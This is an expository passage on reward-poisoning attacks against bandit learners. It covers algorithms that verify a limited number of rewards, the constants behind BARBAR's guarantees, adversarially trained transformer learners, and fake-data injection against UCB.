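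## Capping the damage by checking some rewards

The learners described so far cannot check their rewards, so an attacker who can falsify enough of them will always succeed. Rangi and colleagues therefore study a learner that can obtain a limited number of rewards the attacker cannot alter.

In each round, the learner pulls an arm and decides whether to verify the reward, for example by auditing a record or fetching the reward over a secure channel. If it verifies, it observes the true reward. Otherwise, it observes whatever the after-choice attacker reports. Verifying every reward would make all attacks harmless, but each check costs money, so the learner has to manage with fewer.

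### Learning only from checked rewards

Secure-ETC (short for "explore then commit") works in two stages.

1. It tries the arms and checks every reward until it has identified the best arm, with an error probability of at most 1/T.
2. It pulls that arm in all remaining rounds and ignores the rewards.

The attacker cannot alter rewards in the first stage, and rewards in the second stage don't affect the learner, so the amount of corruption doesn't matter. The expected number of checks is of order Σ log T/Δ², the usual number of pulls needed to rule out the worse arms. The expected regret is of order Σ log T/Δ, as for a good learner that nobody attacks, and the risk of choosing the wrong arm as best adds at most 1 to it. For the three ads over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this comes to about 1,470 checks and a loss of 173 clicks. However, this relies on click rates staying the same,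 because the platform learns nothing after the first stage.

The first stage cannot have a fixed length, because the number of pulls it needs depends on the gaps, which the learner does not know. In rare cases it lasts until the end of the run. As an alternative, Rangi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, Secure-UCB, intended to mix exploration and exploitation better. *Secure-UCB* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same paper, describes the algorithm in full.

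Secure-UCB pulls the arm with the highest value of

average checked reward + √(400 log T/N),

where N is the number of checked rewards from that arm. It checks the new reward if N is at most 1200 log T/g², where g is a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. To calculate g, the learner takes the leading arm's lower confidence limit and subtracts the highest upper limit among the other arms. If the result is negative, g is zero. At first g is zero, so the learner checks everything.

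With high probability, the learner skips checks only when it pulls the best arm. UCB with honest rewards pulls a suboptimal arm with gap Δ at most about 900 log T/Δ² times. Since g is at most the smallest gap, an arm needs at least 1200 log T/(smallest gap)² pulls before the learner skips a check on it, and no suboptimal arm gets that many.

In practice, Secure-UCB is also an explore-then-commit algorithm. In the published listing, an unchecked reward changes neither the average nor N, and the bonus depends on T instead of the current round. All three therefore stay fixed after the first unchecked round, and the learner pulls the same arm until the end. The constants are also so large that, with a smallest gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the threshold is at least 1.66 million and the learner would check every reward.

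### Why fewer checks are not enough

If the attacker reports zero for every unchecked reward, the learner gets information only from its checks. Rangi and colleagues use the fact that after n checks, the probability of choosing a wrong arm is at least about e^(−nI). I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of the two arms that are hardest to tell apart, and it measures how much one check helps to distinguish them.

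For logarithmic regret over T rounds, this probability has to fall to roughly 1/T, which takes about (log T)/I checks. For ads 1 and 2, I is about 0.02, so the platform needs nearly 700 checks over a million rounds. With only 200 checks, it would show a wrong ad at least about 1.8% of the time and lose 1,800 clicks, ten times the regret of Secure-ETC.

Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of checks is below (log T)^(1−α)/I for some α between 0 and 1, regret grows faster than any power of log T. They state this for "consistent" learners, defined as those that base each choice on their history. That definition is too broad, because a learner that always shows ad 1 satisfies it and has no regret on this platform. The theorem makes sense only for learners that can find the best arm whichever one it is.

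### A fixed number of checks

When two arms are nearly equal, Secure-ETC can need more checks than are worth making. If ad 2's click rate were 0.59, the platform would need about 138,000 checks to prevent a loss of at most 10,000 clicks. The platform might prefer to set a budget of B checks.

Rangi and colleagues prove that for any T and any B of at least K, there is a problem on which every learner has regret of at least order

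T√(K/B)

if the attacker can use unlimited corruption. In the proof, one arm chosen at random has mean 1/2 + ε and the others have mean 1/2. The attacker makes every unchecked reward look like a fair coin toss. With ε = 0.25√(K/B), B checks are too few to find the better arm reliably.

Rangi and colleagues conclude that full recovery is impossible unless B is of order T, meaning that no budget of lower order is enough for all problems at once. Order log T checks are still enough for any particular problem, because the two results fix the gaps and the budget in a different order. In Secure-ETC's guarantee, the gaps are fixed first, and the number of checks then grows like log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on those gaps. In the impossibility result, the budget is fixed first, and the gaps are then chosen small enough to make it insufficient. With three arms and B = 10,000, the gap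 ε in the hard problem is 0.0043. Secure-ETC would need on the order of K log T/ε² checks there, which is 2.2 million for a million rounds.

"Full recovery" also has a different meaning here, which is matching the worst-case regret of order √(KT) that a learner can achieve without an attack. The lower bound T√(K/B) is that low only if B is of order T. With a smaller budget, regret can still be sublinear. For example, B = √T gives a lower bound of order T^(3/4) for a fixed number of arms.

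The impossibility proof uses only the expected number of checks, so the contradiction does not come from Secure-ETC limiting only that number. The expected number in the proof is calculated for a problem where all arms are equal. On that problem, Secure-ETC finds no best arm and checks nearly every reward.

Rangi and colleagues also show that regret and the number of checks must add up to at least order T^(2/3) on some problem. If the platform counts a check as equal to a lost click, it must therefore expect a combined loss of around 10,000 clicks in the worst case over a million rounds, ignoring constants. With a budget of about T^(2/3) checks, regret and the number of checks are of the same order.

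### Secure-BARBAR

BARBAR already limits the damage a before-choice attacker can cause with corruption C. Secure-BARBAR adds a limit that holds for any C. The learner checks the first B/K pulls of each arm and keeps the average of those rewards as a reference. It then runs BARBAR's epochs with one change. If an arm's average in an epoch differs from its reference by more than

(old gap estimate)/16 + √(K ln(2/β)/(2B)),

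the learner moves it back to that distance. The second term is the sampling error of the reference, which exceeds it with probability at most β for each arm.

In an epoch of N rounds with corruption C_m, the average used by the learner is then wrong by at most

min( 2C_m/N, √(2K ln(2/β)/B) ) + (old gap estimate)/16.

The first term in the minimum is BARBAR's usual protection, and the second comes from the checks. With three ads, B = 10,000 and β = 0.05, the second term is 0.047. The attacker cannot increase this error by waiting until the checks end, because the reference stays in use for the rest of the run.

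Rangi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, true regret is at most of order

K · min( C, T√(K/B) ) + Σ log T/Δ,

up to logarithmic factors. They summarise the corruption term as min(C, T/√B), which treats K as a constant.

### Inverting a bound with a cap

For damage below about T/√B, the bound can be inverted as it is for BARBAR, and the corruption an attacker provably needs grows linearly with the damage. Above T/√B, no amount of corruption can cause the damage, except in the small fraction of runs where the bound fails. With T = 1,000,000 and B = 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and K, an attacker needs at least about 5,000 units of corruption to make the platform lose 5,000 clicks. She cannot make it lose 20,000 even if she falsifies every unchecked reward. Without checks, a robust learner only increases the corruption needed to cause larger losses.

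The table gives the cap for three budgets over a million rounds, again without constants or logarithms. The last column is the loss from showing all three ads equally often during the checks.

| Budget B | Share of rounds checked | Cap, T/√B | Cap with the factors of K, KT√(K/B) | Clicks lost during the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 31,600 | 164,000 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 |
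| 100,000 | 10% | 3,200 | 16,400 | 16,700 |

A takeover by ad 2 would lose the platform 100,000 clicks. Under the simplified cap, 1,000 checks are enough to rule this out, but including the factors of K raises the number of checks needed. These figures show how the cap scales with B, but they are not guarantees, because the constants in the proof are very large.

The last column matters because the stated theorem omits a term found at the end of Rangi and colleagues' proof. The proof puts the checks in a separate first phase, which adds B times the average gap to the regret, or at most B. With 100,000 checks, this loss is larger than the simplified cap. The published listing instead makes the checks during BARBAR's ordinary epochs. The first epoch pulls all arms equally often anyway, so checks made then add no regret.

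The cap cannot be much lower than order T√(K/B), even for a before-choice attacker. In the hard problem above, this attacker can hide the better arm by lowering its reward by ε on average in every round. For three arms and B = 10,000, this uses about 4,300 units of corruption over a million rounds. The constants in the proof imply that the learner loses at least 1,700 units of reward.

### Limited checks against an attacker who sees the choice

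A simpler learner can cap the damage from an after-choice attacker as well. It spends its B checks equally on all arms, then commits to the arm with the highest checked average. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β, the gap of the chosen arm is at most

√(2K ln(2K/β)/B).

For three ads, B = 10,000 and β = 0.05, this is 0.054. Ad 2's gap is larger, at 0.1, so the learner commits to ad 1 and loses about 1,700 clicks, all during the checks. This figure includes all constants and holds against any attacker.

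The drawback is that the learner ignores all unchecked rewards, even if nobody is falsifying them. If two ads' click rates differ by 0.01, it may commit to the worse ad and lose about 10,000 clicks without any attack. A better learner would use unchecked rewards to find the best arm when there is little corruption, and rely on its checks when there is a lot. Secure-BARBAR does this against the before-choice attacker.

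For the after-choice attacker, Rangi and colleagues only sketch a result. They propose adding checked averages to Robust Phased Elimination and state a regret bound of order min(C, T/√B) · log T, up to further logarithmic factors. This bound must be missing a term for the clean regret, since it is zero when C is zero. The learner also has to know C in advance, and they leave the case of unknown C open.

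Such a learner may not be able to do as well as Secure-BARBAR when C is unknown. Suppose two arms differ by somewhat less than 1/√B, so B checks cannot reliably show which is better. Whenever the learner pulls the better arm without checking, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that arm look worse than the other. A learner with low clean regret then seldom pulls the better arm, so corruption of about twice the clean regret is enough, as in the general attack. With constant probability, the damage is of order T/√B. The checks still cap the damage, but an after-choice attacker can reach the cap's order of magnitude with little corruption.

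A later paper, *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026), proves a result for a fixed limit on the number of checks. Several learners work on the same problem, and each reward has several components, which the learners combine into a single score. Before acting, the attacker sees which arm was chosen and whether its reward will be checked. When a learner recommends an arm to the others, it can attach a confidence interval calculated only from checked rewards.

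Once the total number of checks reaches order K log T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, these intervals are narrow enough to rule out every suboptimal arm. All the learners then settle on the best arm, and their regret no longer depends on the amount of corruption. For a single learner with the three ads, this takes about 4,100 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constants. In Shi's simulation with 20 arms, 10,000 rounds and corruption proportional to the total number of pulls, regret fell sharply once the number of checks passed the threshold.

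For a single learner, this is close to Secure-ETC's guarantee, but with a fixed limit on the number of checks. For fewer checks, Shi proves only a bound that grows linearly with the corruption. The confidence intervals in that analysis include the amount of corruption on each arm, so the learner would have to know that amount. The problem therefore remains unsolved for a learner that does not know the attacker's budget and has too few checks to identify the best arm. Rangi and colleagues also leave open whether a weaker check would help if it revealed only whether a reward is false, not the true reward.

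## What the guarantees are worth at finite horizons

An order of growth leaves out constants, and over a fixed number of rounds the constants can determine whether a guarantee offers any protection. Gupta and colleagues state the constants in their proof for BARBAR, so we can calculate its certified cost. Suppose a platform has only ads 1 and 2, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and runs BARBAR for a million rounds with a failure probability of δ = 0.01.

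### BARBAR over a million rounds

The factor λ, which sets how often BARBAR pulls each arm, is

λ = 1024 · ln((8K/δ) · log₂ T) = 1024 · ln(1,600 × 19.93) ≈ 10,619.

In each epoch, the learner plans to show each ad λ/(gap estimate)² times. The lowest possible gap estimate starts at 1 and halves each epoch. The table shows how the epochs proceed when nobody attacks.

| Epoch | Length in rounds | Ends at round | Share of showings for ad 2 |
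|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 85,000 | 106,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 340,000 | 446,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,359,000 | 1,805,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 3,967,000 | 5,772,000 | 31% |
| 6 | 12,024,000 | 17,797,000 | 10% |

After epoch 3 the lowest possible estimate is 1/8, which is above the true gap of 0.1. Both ads therefore have the same estimate and get equal showings in epoch 4, and the run stops 41% of the way through that epoch. The platform loses 50,000 clicks, as many as if it had chosen an ad at random for each visitor, and half as many as it would lose if ad 2 took over.

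The guarantee is weaker still. Collecting the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof gives, for two arms and with probability 0.99, a true regret of at most

2,048 · λ · log₂ T/Δ + 1,024 · C.

(The published proof gives 512 instead of 1,024, but only because it drops the first term of a geometric series.) At a million rounds, the bound's first term is 4.3 billion clicks, but the platform can lose at most 100,000. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a takeover requires any corruption.

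| Horizon | Clicks lost in a takeover | First term of the bound | Certified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 4.3 billion | 0 |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 6.8 billion | 0 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 8.4 billion | 1.6 million |
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 9.2 billion | 89 million |

The certified cost becomes positive at about 83 billion rounds. Even then it approaches only ΔT/1,024, or about one false click per 10,000 rounds.

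BARBAR becomes useful much sooner than its proof does. Without an attack, its loss falls to a tenth of the takeover loss after roughly 40 million rounds. A platform with a million visitors a day would reach that point in 40 days, but it would wait almost 230 years before the proof guaranteed anything. Much of the difference arises because the proof allows a loss of 2,048λ/Δ in each of log₂ T epochs, while BARBAR loses only about λ/Δ in a late epoch when there is no attack. A million rounds also contain only four epochs, whereas the proof allows for twenty.

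### A weak certificate does not mean a cheap attack

A certified cost of zero means that the proof does not rule out any attack, but the proof does not supply one either. Working through BARBAR's rules directly shows that poisoning it over this horizon requires a large amount of corruption.

The attacker can influence the choice of ads only by raising ad 1's gap estimate above its minimum. After epoch 1 the minimum is 1/2, and BARBAR's cautious estimate of the best mean adds 1/16, so ad 2 must appear at least 0.56 better than ad 1, when it is actually 0.1 worse. Each ad is shown about 10,619 times, so shifting the difference between their averages by 0.66 takes about 7,000 units of corruption. Starting in epoch 2 would take 16,000 units, and starting in epoch 3 would take 41,000. Seeing each choice first barely helps her, because the learner is still showing both ads equally often.

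These amounts only reach the threshold. To do substantial damage, she could use about 62,000 units of corruption in epoch 3 to raise ad 1's gap estimate to 1/4. The learner would then show ad 2 in 80% of the remaining rounds, and the platform would lose another 16,600 clicks, about one for every four units of corruption. Even if an attacker falsified every reward, the learner would still show ad 1 about 45,000 times.

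Under UCB, by contrast, erasing about 265 clicks lets ad 2 take over. But without an attack, UCB would lose only about 900 clicks over the same million rounds. A platform minimizing expected losses should prefer BARBAR only if it thinks the chance of such an attack is about one half or more. BARBAR resists poisoning here mainly because it has learned very little that an attacker could corrupt.

Newer versions do somewhat better. BARBAT, from Hu and Chen, replaces the factor 1,024 in λ with 256, though its logarithm is larger and grows with each epoch. For these two ads, it starts to favour ad 1 at about round 657,000 and loses 42,000 clicks by the end. CBARBAR, from Xu and Li's *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2021), keeps the 1,024 but shows the current leader extra times in every epoch. It would show ad 1 in about two thirds of rounds from the second epoch onwards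 and lose around 34,000 clicks.

Reducing λ would make BARBAR learn faster. At a hundredth of the prescribed value, it would begin to favour ad 1 after about 18,000 rounds. But the proof uses λ to bound the probability that an average is badly wrong, and at this setting that bound exceeds 1. The faster learner might still work well, but the proof would no longer guarantee a limit on its regret.

Tsallis-INF has a much stronger guarantee at the same horizon, where an attacker needs at least 48,000 false clicks to make ad 2 take over. That guarantee holds only on average, but it is the only informative one for a platform of this size.

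### Learners trained against an attacker

Experiments can show how learners behave in cases that proofs don't cover. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares standard and robust bandit algorithms with a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. The transformer takes the arms pulled and rewards observed so far as input and outputs a probability for each arm. Its parameters stay fixed during a run, so it learns about the current bandit only from this record. Such a learner is therefore called "in-context".

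The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is an existing model that learns from many example bandits to predict the best arm. It was then trained further against attackers.

1. The training program draws 200 bandit problems and gives each one its own attacker.
2. The transformer plays 500 rounds of each problem while the attacker falsifies some of the rewards.
3. Each attacker adjusts its changes to reduce the learner's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding its budget.
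4. The transformer trains on the poisoned records to predict the truly best arm, which the program supplies.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 for 20 rounds of training, then tested the transformer against attackers from other training runs. Each bandit had five arms with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The attacker chose one fixed shift for each arm, and in each round the shift took effect with probability 0.4. The vector of five shifts could have a length of at most 3, so an attacker who shifted all arms equally could move each by about 1.3.

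The table gives average true regret over 500 rounds. In the last column, each learner faces an attacker trained against that type of learner.

| Learner | No attack | Random shifts | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without it | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
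| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| crUCB, modified | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

For comparison, choosing arms at random would lose about 167 on average, and always pulling the second-best arm would lose about 83. The two robust algorithms did barely better than the standard ones. Adversarial training helped a lot, except against random shifts, where the trained transformer did worst of all.

The robust algorithms also needed changes before they did even this well. Robust Thompson sampling takes an assumed amount of corruption as input. Set to the actual total, about 120, it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. Set to 12.7, the value its designers recommend when the amount is unknown, it lost 49 without any attack, against about 9 for the ordinary version. The tuned version in the table uses 0.5, so the best setting was a tiny fraction of the actual corruption. The other robust algorithm, crUCB,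 discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging. Its original form gave an arm an average of zero when too few rewards were left, and Sasnauskas and colleagues had to change its bonus to correct this.

They did not test the multi-layer race, and they describe such algorithms as theoretical, without practical implementations. If they had included BARBAR, it would have chosen arms at random throughout and lost about 167, because its first epoch with five arms lasts about 54,000 rounds.

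### Corruption that grows with the run

The attacker's budget in this experiment is set per round. Corruption of 120 over 500 rounds is 0.24 per round, and doubling the run would double the total. Total corruption therefore grows linearly in T, whereas a logarithmic total is enough to control UCB.

No worst-case guarantee could protect a learner here, because any bound that uses all-arm corruption must allow a loss of at least about 2C. For C = 120, that is 240, which is more than random play would lose. The results therefore compare learners under more corruption than the guarantees can cover, and do not measure how much corruption an attacker needs.

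The transformer can still do well because these attackers are limited in ways that the theory does not assume. They cannot choose the rounds in which their changes take effect, and they shift each arm's rewards by a fixed amount. About 60% of an arm's rewards remain genuine, and if the shift is large compared with the noise, the false ones form a separate cluster. A learner trained on many such records can plausibly learn to discount the smaller cluster. Sasnauskas and colleagues similarly suggest that training adapts the learner to the likely bandits and kinds of corruption.

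The results for a smaller budget fit this account. With the budget reduced from 3 to 1, shifts were harder to distinguish from noise, and the adversarially trained transformer kept almost none of its advantage over Thompson sampling. The transformer lost 29.3 and Thompson sampling lost 30.1, each under an attacker trained against it.

Another test used a second transformer as the attacker, which could adapt its changes to the history of the run. The learner trained only on fixed shifts lost 88.1 against this attacker, compared with 22.8 against fixed shifts in the same experiments. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the loss to 37.1 but raised the loss without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. This learner has no regret bound to invert, so its resistance is known only for the attackers tried so far. Its training also requires problems whose best arm is already known. When the program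 supplied the second-best arm 30% of the time, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

### What a unit of corruption costs an attacker

Every certified cost is measured in units of reward, and what the attacker pays per unit depends on how she gets false rewards into the system. An attacker who can edit a database pays per edit, while one who posts reviews pays per account or per review and cannot remove genuine customers' reviews.

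Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) study the second kind of attacker in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. She adds fake records, each consisting of an arm and a valid reward, and the learner treats them as genuine. She can choose any arm, not just the one the learner last pulled. They measure her effort both by the number of fake records and by the total distance between the fake rewards and their arms' true means.

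Suppose ad 1 has had 1,000 showings and 600 clicks, and an attacker wants to lower its recorded click rate to 0.4. She could erase 200 clicks. If she can only add records, she needs 500 showings without a click, which count as 300 in the distance measure (500 × 0.6). To lower the rate to 0.1, she would have to erase 500 clicks or add 5,000 records. The effort needed for the same effect on the learner can thus differ tenfold, and the difference grows as the target rate approaches zero.

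Against UCB, the attacker still adds only on the order of log T records. Zeng and colleagues' attacker waits until the learner has pulled a competing arm (log T)/δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a margin she chooses. She then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to push the arm's average below the target arm's by 3σδ₀ plus an allowance for sampling error. With N records, the arm's bonus is 3σ√(log t/N), which stays below 3σδ₀ until round e^(Nδ₀²). That round is beyond the horizon because N now exceeds (log T)/δ₀², so UCB never pulls the arm again.

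A burst of bad reviews might attract attention, so the analysis also covers an attacker who can add only a few records at a time and must wait between batches. Each batch keeps the learner from choosing the arm until the next one arrives, and the total number of records is of the same order as before.

The experiments ran both attacks against UCB for a million rounds, using ten films from MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset, with the least popular film as the target. With δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 pulls of each competing film. Both attacks made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time, even when batches contained at most ten records. When the same number of fake records was added at random times, UCB chose the target only 0.02% of the time. An operator who counts fake records without regard to timing could badly misjudge the danger.

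Proofs about attacks can be as loose as proofs about defences. The theorem for these attacks assumes that the target's mean reward exceeds the lowest possible reward by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. In the film experiment this is about 5.7, which is impossible because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attack still worked, and Zeng and colleagues note that a much weaker condition at the moment of injection is enough.

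Their learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing. They also point out that genuine feedback on arms the learner did not choose would dilute the fake records. If such feedback arrives at a constant rate, for example because customers review restaurants the app never recommended to them, the attacker may need a number of fake records that grows linearly with T.

### Fake visits

The regret bounds for robust learners apply if the platform learns only from ads it chose to show and the attacker has to send fake visitors. A bot cannot choose which ad it gets, so we can treat its response to each possible ad as fixed before the visit. These responses change each ad's reward by at most 1, so the all-arm corruption is at most the number of fake visits. The bounds do not cover an attacker who can add records for any arm she likes.

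For Tsallis-INF, the certified bound then means that at least 48,000 of a million visits must be fake for ad 2 to take over. A little over 91,000 are enough. If bots make up one visit in eleven, never click on ad 1 and always click on ad 2, both ads appear to have a click rate of about 0.545, and a few more bots put ad 2 ahead. An intruder who could edit the records after each choice would need fewer than 5,000 changes. The bot operator needs more because the total also includes all the fake visits on which the platform shows ad 2.

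The attacker's cost in dollars depends on the price of a fake visit as well as the certified number of visits. If a fake visit cost 1 cent and each lost click cost the platform 10 cents, the certified 48,000 visits would cost the attacker $480, and the takeover would cost the platform $10,000. Over a longer run both amounts would grow roughly in proportion, so linear growth in the certified number of visits does not by itself make an attack unprofitable.
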